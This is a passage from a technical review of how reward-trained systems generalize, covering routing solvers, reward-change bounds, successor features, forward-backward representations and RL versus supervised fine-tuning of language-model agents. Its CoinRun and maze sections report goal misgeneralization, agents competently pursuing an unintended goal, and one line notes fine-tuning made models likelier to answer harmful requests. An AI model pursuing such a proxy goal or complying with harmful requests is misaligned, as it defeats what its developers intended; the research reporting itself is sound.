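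The CVRP results are much stronger evidence for the new layers. On uniform maps, POMO and MixRoute are almost equal, with gaps of −0.93% and −1.03%. When the customers lie in a ring, POMO's gap rises to 7.11%, while MixRoute's is −0.87%. On stripes, the gaps are 8.30% for POMO and 1.13% for MixRoute. Both solvers trained on uniform maps with the same kind of reward, so neither the training maps nor the reward can explain why only POMO does much worse on rings. Some of the difference could come from the training runs, because Yi and colleagues trained MixRoute themselves but used a published copy of POMO.

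The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of change. On CVRPLIB, MixRoute reduced POMO's average gap from 11.80% to 7.94%, which is still much larger than its gap on 100-customer maps. When Yi and colleagues changed the width of the delivery windows, MixRoute did worse than POMO, with a gap of 12.55% compared with 7.73%.

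## What happens when the reward function changes

Pan and colleagues warn that reward-trained solvers may struggle with "different reward functions." The phrase could mean a fixed formula that gives new values on new instances, a formula that changes without any sign of it in the policy's input, or a new formula supplied at test time to a policy built to accept one. Their routing tests involve only the first case.

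### New values from a fixed formula

Let $L(x,\tau)$ be the length of tour $\tau$ on map $x$. Multiplying every coordinate by a positive number $k$ multiplies every distance by $k$ as well, so

$$r(kx,\tau)=-L(kx,\tau)=-k\,L(x,\tau)=k\,r(x,\tau)$$

If a map shrinks to a tenth of its size, tours of length 7.8 and 7.9 become 0.78 and 0.79. Every reward changes, but the best tour stays the same, and the second is still 1.3% longer. Adding the same fixed penalty to every tour of a map also changes all the rewards but not their order.

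These values can matter during training, because subtracting a group-mean baseline leaves their scale in the updates. At test time the weights are frozen. The solver receives coordinates and returns a tour, which the program measures only so the experimenter can evaluate it.

If the solver builds a worse tour on the shrunken map, the cause must be the unfamiliar coordinates in its input. An engineer can fix this by enlarging the map before running the solver, but rescaling can't make a clustered map uniform. Worse performance on clustered maps also can't be a reaction to new reward values, because the solver doesn't receive rewards when it runs. The numerical reward could only have contributed earlier, by affecting the weights during training.

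### A change missing from the input

Suppose a new toll on one road is equivalent to 0.5 units of distance. The shortest tour uses that road and has length 7.8, and the shortest tour that avoids it has length 7.9. With the toll, their costs are 8.3 and 7.9.

The solver computes its probabilities $\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$ from the coordinates $x$, which don't include the toll, so the probabilities are the same before and after the change, whatever the solver's weights. A solver that used to find the shortest tour still finds it, but that tour now costs 5.1% more than necessary. Training on more maps would not help, and neither would training on comparisons if the program that compared the tours measured only their length. The solver needs either the toll as an input and training on maps with different tolls, or new training under the new reward.

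How much can such a change cost? Suppose the old reward $r$ and the new reward $r'$ never differ by more than $e$ in a single step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Let $V_r(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. A fixed policy behaves the same under both rewards, so its two returns can differ by at most

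$$e+\gamma e+\gamma^2e+\dots=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

Now let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the best policy under $r$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the best under $r'$. Then

$$V_{r'}(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\le\;V_r(\pi_{\text{new}})+\frac{e}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;V_r(\pi_{\text{old}})+\frac{e}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;V_{r'}(\pi_{\text{old}})+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The outer steps switch between the two rewards. The middle step holds because no policy has a higher value than $\pi_{\text{old}}$ under the old reward. The old policy therefore loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves the same bound in a slightly different way.

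With $e=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10, so the loss is at most a fifth of the largest possible return. The loss can reach 2. Suppose two machines each give a reward of 0.5 per step and the old policy always uses machine A. If A's reward falls to 0.4 and B's rises to 0.6, the old policy earns 4 and the best policy earns 6.

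A similar argument without discounting gives a tighter limit for the toll. If the toll adds between 0 and 0.5 to the cost of a tour, the old best tour can be at most 0.5 worse than the new best one. In the example it is 0.4 worse. These bounds assume that the old policy was optimal. A trained network's own errors add to this loss, and they can be large on unfamiliar instances.

### The moved coin

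Two reward functions can also agree on every training level and disagree elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed the consequences in CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 and normally lies at the right edge of the level. The researchers trained agents on ordinary levels, then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

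Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. On unfamiliar instances, a policy keeps its skills but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. In this experiment, reaching the coin was worth 10 throughout, and only the levels changed. But in training, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" always coincided, so a reward for reaching the end would have given the same returns, advantages and updates.

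In the bound above, $e$ is zero on the training levels, so a policy that is best for one goal is also best for the other. Once the coin moves, $e$ is 10, and $2e/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds the highest return possible in the game, so the bound guarantees nothing. Preference comparisons would not have helped, since any two training attempts rank the same under both goals.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava rather than any tendency to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues also corrected for accidental collection, by working out how often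 an agent would hit an invisible coin.

They found the same kind of failure in other games:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although the extra keys were useless.

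Langosco and colleagues also found that the critic's value estimates in CoinRun were much higher near the end of a level, and that a visible coin made no detectable difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but in all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running right. Although both had trained on the same rewards, the policy's behaviour fitted a goal of moving right, while the critic's estimates fitted a goal of reaching the wall.

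The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the moved coin example to explain how an AI system can acquire unintended goals. It distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers or users give the system a goal that imperfectly represents what they want.

### Training levels that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where the two goals require different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with training coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

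Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common levels that separate the goals have to be, testing shares from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner, and in a version of the keys game, ordinary training failed until the share reached about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

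They also prove that training can leave the problem unsolved when the levels that distinguish the goals are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 2% of levels distinguish the goals, a policy can fail on all of them, play perfectly on the rest and still meet that standard.

The proposed remedy replaces the average return with regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the policy's return on it. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else. A second program looks for levels with high regret and uses them more often in training. If training keeps regret below a small number $\varepsilon$ on every level, the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of those levels.

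In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate regret exactly, remained robust in all three games even at one level in 100,000. But exact regret is rarely available, so the practical versions estimate the best possible return from the highest return so far on the same level. In the keys game, agents seldom achieved a high return by chance on the levels that separated the goals, so the estimates were poor, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

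These methods also need levels that distinguish between the goals. When the training generator never produced any, the methods worked only if their edits could create some. Zhou and colleagues' scheduler for routing uses a similar principle, picking the layouts with the largest optimality gaps more often.

As a different remedy, the agent in *CoinRun* (2023) kept learning on levels with moved coins, without rewards. It went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Because it trained on the new kind of level, this is not zero-shot transfer.

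Retraining an agent under a new reward does not necessarily erase its old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair. The agents still tended to choose objects with the shape or colour of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. Two agents that finished training on the same reward could therefore choose differently on new pairs.

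The agents' choices were largely consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent. These scores predicted, with 89.73% accuracy, which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour. When several goals fit the reward, details of the set-up can evidently affect which one a policy learns.

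### Successor features

A policy can respond to a new reward if it receives that reward as an input. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as a problem in which the agent gets a reward function at test time and must produce a policy for it without further planning or learning. "Zero-shot" here refers to a new reward, usually in a familiar environment, whereas in the routing tests it refers to new maps.

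Barreto and colleagues begin by splitting the reward into features $\phi$, which describe what happens in a step, and weights $w$, which give the value of each feature:

$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')\cdot w$$

For an animal, the features could be the food and water it gets in a step. Hunger and thirst change the weights, but they don't change where the food and water are. The expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ splits in the same way:

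$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi_t\Big]\cdot w=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the feature vector $t$ steps from now. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights $w$, so an agent can learn them once and combine them with any new $w$.

For example, suppose an agent is on a line of squares, with food one square to its left and water two squares to its right. Each disappears when the agent collects it. One of the agent's two stored policies goes to the food and stops, and the other goes to the water and stops. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no discount on first-step rewards, its options are as follows.

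| First move, then stored policy | $\psi$ (food, water) | Value if both are worth 1 | Value if food is worth −1, water 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then food policy | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Left, then water policy | (1, 0.729) | 1.729 | −0.271 |
| Right, then food policy | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Right, then water policy | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Generalized policy improvement picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy $\pi_i$:

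$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

If food and water are both worth 1, the agent goes left. It repeats the calculation on every square, so after eating the food it turns round and walks to the water. Its return is 1.729, compared with 1 and 0.9 for the stored policies by themselves. If the food becomes harmful, the agent goes straight to the water. Neither change in reward requires any training.

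Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact successor features, the combined policy is never worse than the best stored one. If the values $\psi\cdot w$ contain errors of up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They also bound the distance from the optimum:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big)$$

Here $w_j$ are the weights for which the agent has stored optimal policies, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. The first term is the earlier bound, since $\phi_{\max}\lVert w-w_j\rVert$ limits how much the two rewards can differ in one step. The agent is therefore sure to do well if it has already solved a task with similar weights.

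In one experiment, the agent collected objects in four rooms, and the objects' values changed 250 times. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reuses old policies. The agent kept learning after each change, so this was not a zero-shot test. In another, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four targets also improved at reaching eight others. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so they covered the test tasks in advance.

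The method's main restriction is that its features must be chosen in advance. In the example, no weights for food and water could express a reward for eating only after drinking. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

### Forward-backward representations

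In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) predicted which states an agent will visit, which removed the need to choose features. For example, suppose an agent can stay at the start, enter room 1 or enter room 2, and can never leave either room. If we discount visits by 0.9 per step and include the agent's present position, entering room 1 gives totals of 1 for the start, 9 for room 1 and 0 for room 2. Entering room 2 gives totals of 1, 0 and 9. If the reward is 1 for each step in room 1 and 2 for each step in room 2, entering room 1 is worth 9 and entering room 2 is worth 18.

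The totals for staying depend on what the agent does next. They are 1.9, 0 and 8.1 if it then enters room 2, giving a value of 16.2, and 1.9, 8.1 and 0 if it enters room 1. Predicted visits therefore depend on the policy, and the best policy depends on the reward.

The full collection of discounted visits under a policy is its successor measure, $M^\pi$. Multiplying each visit by its reward and adding up gives the value of an action. Storing $M^\pi$ separately for every possible policy is out of the question, so the method compresses it into two networks, $F$ (forward) and $B$ (backward):

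$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

The code $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers that represents a reward function, and $\rho$ is the frequency of each state and action in the training data. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent explores and records its moves, without any rewards.
2. Training draws random codes $z$ and defines $\pi_z$ as the policy that picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. It adjusts both networks until $F\cdot B$ matches the visits under $\pi_z$. The target counts the current visit and adds $\gamma$ times the visits that the networks predict from the next state.
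3. When someone supplies a reward $r$, the program computes its code, $z_r=\mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s,a)B(s,a)]$.
4. The agent follows $\pi_{z_r}$.

This works because multiplying $F(s,a,z_r)$ by $z_r$ gives the sum of $F\cdot B\,\rho\,r$ over all states and actions. That is the sum of visits times rewards, which is the value of the action under $\pi_{z_r}$. The policy therefore picks the action with the highest true value under that same policy, and a policy that does this in every state is optimal. In the two-room example, $z$ could be the list of rewards for the three places, up to a scaling factor.

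The code makes it easy to add a restriction after training. To reach a target while avoiding certain places, Touati and Ollivier take $B$ of the target and subtract a multiple of $B$ for each forbidden place. An ordinary policy can't respond to this kind of change, just as it can't respond to the toll. Adding the codes of two targets sends the agent to the nearer one. Touati and Ollivier showed both techniques in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

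### How well the zero-shot methods work

Forward-backward representations can in theory handle any reward function, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, but the $d$ numbers the method uses to represent a reward can't capture every detail. The method also treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. With $d=25$, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped next to its goal in a small maze. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, a $d$ of about 100 was enough.

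Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that a representation can be exact only if its dimension $d$ is at least the number of state-action pairs. If $d$ is smaller, the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

They also tested whether training finds the exact solution when one exists, using the same layout of a start and two rooms without exits. After 100,000 updates, the networks had not reached it. Training $F$ requires the visits of a policy that depends on $F$, so each update to $F$ also changes its training target. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence therefore fails, although they don't prove that convergence is impossible.

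The proposed alternative, one-step FB, predicts visits only for the fixed policy that collected the data, then uses those predictions to improve on that policy once. This made training stable in the small example, but one improvement may not be enough to reach the best policy. The table gives average scores on some of the paper's ten groups of tasks. The first three rows show returns, and the last three show the percentage of goals reached.

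| Tasks | Standard FB | One-step FB | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Over all ten groups, one-step FB averages 1.4 times the score of standard FB. No method is best in every group, and none reaches more than 34% of the goals in any goal-reaching group. In an earlier, more encouraging study, *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) found that, given good exploration data, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on each reward directly. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method for their comparison because, they note, papers using their benchmarks have reported inconsistent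 results.

Data quality matters because the agent often learns from a fixed log of past behaviour. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training can then produce wrong estimates for actions the log doesn't cover.

The method also requires a fully specified reward. According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), the agent computes $z$ once and acts as if its estimate of the reward were correct. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, infer $z$ from preference comparisons instead. Some objectives, such as visiting all places equally often, are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method is generally suboptimal for these objectives, because it always picks a single best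 action in each state, while the objective may require choosing at random.

In all these methods, the reward changes but the environment stays the same. An agent that has explored one maze can pursue new goals in that maze. A routing solver always has the same goal, to find the shortest tour, but every map is new. Good zero-shot results with new rewards are therefore not evidence that a policy will perform well on clustered maps.

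## Language models trained with verifiable rewards

A game-playing agent or a routing solver usually starts from random weights, so almost everything it can do comes from its training instances. A language model starts reward training after it has been pretrained to predict text from a large and varied collection. It can already give a sensible answer to most prompts, including many that its reward training will never contain. Reward training on mathematics can therefore fail to improve the model's other abilities, or it can damage them.

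A verifiable reward comes from a program, which might compare the model's final answer with a known one or run its code against a set of tests. The reward is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's own answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it was before reward training. The second term penalises drift away from that model, and some experimenters leave it out by setting $\beta$ to zero. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of imitation. It raises $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for example answers that people or another model have written.

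Reward training can only reinforce answers that the model itself produces. If the model samples eight answers to a problem and all are wrong, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model. SFT raises the probability of an example answer even if the model was very unlikely to produce it, so it can move the model much further from its starting point. This is some reason to expect reward training to do less damage than SFT. Damage is still possible because the same weights process every prompt, so an update that helps with algebra can also change how the model uses a shopping website.

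### A card game with a changed rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. In its card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test prompt states this rule.

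For a hand of jack, king, 5 and 5, $5\times5-10\div10=24$ is a solution under the training rule. Under the new rule that approach fails, but $11+13+5-5=24$ works. The program that checks the answers also follows the new rule, so the reward function has changed. The change appears in the policy's input, unlike the hidden toll in the routing example.

In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and is tested with relative ones such as "left". Chu and colleagues also ran tests that changed only the images, using red cards after training on black ones, and cities around the world after training on New York. Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation.

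| Test | Starting model | After reward training | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new rule | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game in images, new rule | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game in images, new card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

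(For navigation with new directions, the figures count single steps, not whole routes.)

Reward training improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reward training were especially prone to overfitting. In the card game, however, most of the difference under the new rule comes from SFT making the model worse, and the reward-trained model still fails on about 85% of hands.

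The model could revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. In the text version of the card game, the improvement under the new rule was 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking in training but only 0.5 points with one. SFT also did poorly on the card game with images under the training rule itself, and ten more runs with different settings didn't fix this, so overfitting doesn't fully explain its low scores there.

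Reward training also could not restore the model's ability to generalize. When Chu and colleagues started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule whatever the prompt stated. Reward training without any SFT failed too, because the checking program could not score the base model's rambling answers.

### Better supervised training

The harm from SFT depends heavily on how it is done. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 20,480 mathematics problems. The example answers contained a long chain of thought, in which a model tries approaches, checks them and backtracks. After one pass through the data, the model followed the familiar pattern of improving a lot at mathematics, improving little at coding and science, and getting worse at following instructions.

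They then kept training for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. An experimenter who stopped early would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalize. The next table shows final scores for several kinds of training data.

| Training data | Mathematics (AIME24) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
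|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long chain of thought | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same answers, chain of thought removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath, lower-quality solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown game, long chain of thought | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training a model to imitate long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game about combining numbers to reach a target, improved its performance in coding and science. Chu and colleagues used a similar card game but trained without long chains of thought, so their result may reflect their example answers more than imitation in general.

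Repeating training examples did little harm. With the number of updates held fixed, training on 2,500 examples eight times gave a science score of 59.9%, against 46.8% for training on 20,000 examples once. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes. Weaker models gained little from the same data and tended to copy the length of the solutions without the useful habits in them. Supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

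These experiments compare supervised runs with one another. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) directly with reward training in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They note that reward training usually gets far more data. Their version samples eight answers to each problem, while SFT typically gets one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics.

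| Training | Example answers | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| Reward training (GRPO) | Own answers, eight per problem | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | One correct answer per problem | 34.9 |
| SFT on the reward-trained model's answers | One correct answer per problem | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the reward-trained model's answers | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
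| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the reward-trained model | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

With matched numbers of answers, the evidence supports a tie between the best supervised model and the reward-trained one. The supervised model's lead of 0.6 points is small given that each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which excludes variation between training runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best supervised average was 42.6 and the reward-trained average was 42.5.

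The supervised model is largely a copy of the reward-trained policy, so it makes sense that it transfers about as well. It was trained on 138,000 of the policy's answers, about 71% of them wrong, and training on right and wrong answers alike teaches a model to behave like the policy that produced them. This result still depended on running the reward training first. Training on the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model without that reward training, gave only 36.7.

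Answer format may also explain much of the difference between the methods. One of the twelve benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, has questions with up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, probably because it failed to give its answers in a form the scoring program recognises. It scored 0.8% on the related MMLU-Pro+. Leaving out these two benchmarks raises its average to 41.7 and the reward-trained model's to 44.7, which narrows the gap from 8.9 points to 3.0.

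More answers may help because a larger set covers more of the rare solution methods. Hou and colleagues had another language model label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found 138, many of them rare. When they removed solutions that used the rare methods from the training data, the number of correct MMLU-Pro solutions using such methods fell from 108 to 40. Repeating a smaller set of answers did not substitute for adding new ones, even with the same amount of computation. Ren and colleagues' result on repetition suggests the opposite, but their solutions were different, and they also found that more examples helped when the number of repetitions stayed the same.

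Hou and colleagues also analyse a very small network in which every question has $K$ correct answers. Reward training rewards each of them equally, so the network learns to give all $K$ nearly equal probability, and it still succeeds when a new question allows only one. SFT mostly learns whichever answer is common in its examples. It succeeds on answers whose share of the examples is at least $1/\log K$, and scores at most 50% on those with a share below $1/K$. However, the network isn't biased towards any of the correct answers at the start, whereas a pretrained model is, and reward training could strengthen that bias.

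Reward training may have another built-in advantage, since problems that the model always solves or never solves contribute nothing to a group-based update. According to Hou and colleagues, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes RL's better generalization to this automatic selection of medium-difficulty problems. The paper studies models that process images and text, and tries to close the gap between RL and supervised fine-tuning by filtering the supervised data.

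### Training on the test problems

An agent with 200 Procgen levels does much better on those levels than on new ones. To find out whether reward-trained language models also overfit to their training instances, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another directly on its test problems. They scored both on the test problems and calculated the Oracle Performance Gap:

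$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{test}}$ is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test problems and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy of the other copy. A large gap means that training on the test problems helps. The table gives accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Reward, training problems | Reward, test problems | SFT, training problems | SFT, test problems |
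|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 35.5% | 52.2% |

On these benchmarks, reward training causes very little overfitting to individual problems, since training on the test problems brings almost no advantage. The gap stayed below 2% with another training algorithm, with a Llama model and on other kinds of reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained without access to the answers. After training on half of the test problems, they scored almost the same on both halves.

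The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) columns make a poor comparison. SFT lowered accuracy in mathematics so much that even the copy trained on the test answers did worse than the model before fine-tuning. The large gap between the two fine-tuned copies shows that this SFT went badly, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that this was avoidable.

Chen and colleagues attribute the small gap to the benchmarks, arguing that the test problems are too similar to the training problems to reveal anything. Another explanation is that the model may mostly have learned to use skills it already had from pretraining, since reward training on just 10% of the MATH training problems gave 73.6%. On GSM8K, by contrast, training on 10% of the problems brought almost no improvement, while training on the full set brought 3.3 points.

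They then tested for overfitting to the training distribution. They sorted about 45,000 problems by meaning, trained on 2,000 that were close in meaning, and tested on five groups at increasing distances from those. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 7.25 points in the nearest group and by 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 points in the next three, but lowered it by 2.5 points in the farthest. A smaller model's gains also shrank steadily with distance, ending in a loss of 3.75 points. Each group has only 80 problems, so the losses in the farthest group amount to two or three problems and could be chance. The evidence that the benefit shrinks with distance is much stronger than the evidence that training did harm.

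Chen and colleagues also rewrote problems to include a false rule, for example that speed is time divided by distance. When asked for the speed of a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours, the model used the usual formula instead and answered 60. Its accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones. But Chen and colleagues report no score for the model before reward training, which may have relied on the usual formula just as much, so the results don't show that reward training caused the failure.

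### From one environment to another

Language models increasingly work as agents, which take a series of actions and read the results. For an agent, a new environment can change the available actions and the form of the observations as well as the problem. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, question answering with a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game; AlfWorld, a set of household chores; and BabyAI, a grid world. The table shows changes in percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

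| Trained on | Change there | Average change elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 (AlfWorld) |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 (AlfWorld) |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 (SearchQA) |
| AlfWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 (WebShop) |

On average, training raised scores by 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. Most of what the agents learned was specific to one environment, though it usually didn't lower scores in the others. Transfer was greater between related tasks. After training on SearchQA, the model gained 18.5 points on WebShop, where good search queries also matter. Transfer within an environment was very strong; training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the score on its harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

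BabyAI's negative average comes entirely from WebShop, since the other three scores rose by 1.8 points on average. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's listing the valid actions at every step, which leads the agent to depend on the list and struggle without one. If so, the agent resembles the Sonic agent that relied on the scoreboard. However, this explanation doesn't easily fit the smaller model's results. After the same BabyAI training, the 3-billion-parameter agent improved on WebShop, from 15.3% to 28.4%, and got worse on AlfWorld.

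Training on more environments helped, as training on more levels did in CoinRun. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft and 86.3% on WebShop, down from 86.5% before the TextCraft training. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. Xi and colleagues therefore found little sign that reward training in a new environment erases what a model learned in an earlier one.

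Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got less favourable results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used WebShop, AlfWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. The model had already been trained through SFT on all of these except Sokoban. Reward training in any one environment then lowered success in each of the other three.

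| Trained on | Change there | Average change elsewhere | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| AlfWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The losses are large relative to the starting success rates, which were between 14% and 38% in the four environments. These results may differ from Xi and colleagues' because of the starting models. A model that has never practised a kind of task can gain from learning to act in any environment, while a model with some practice has more skill to lose.

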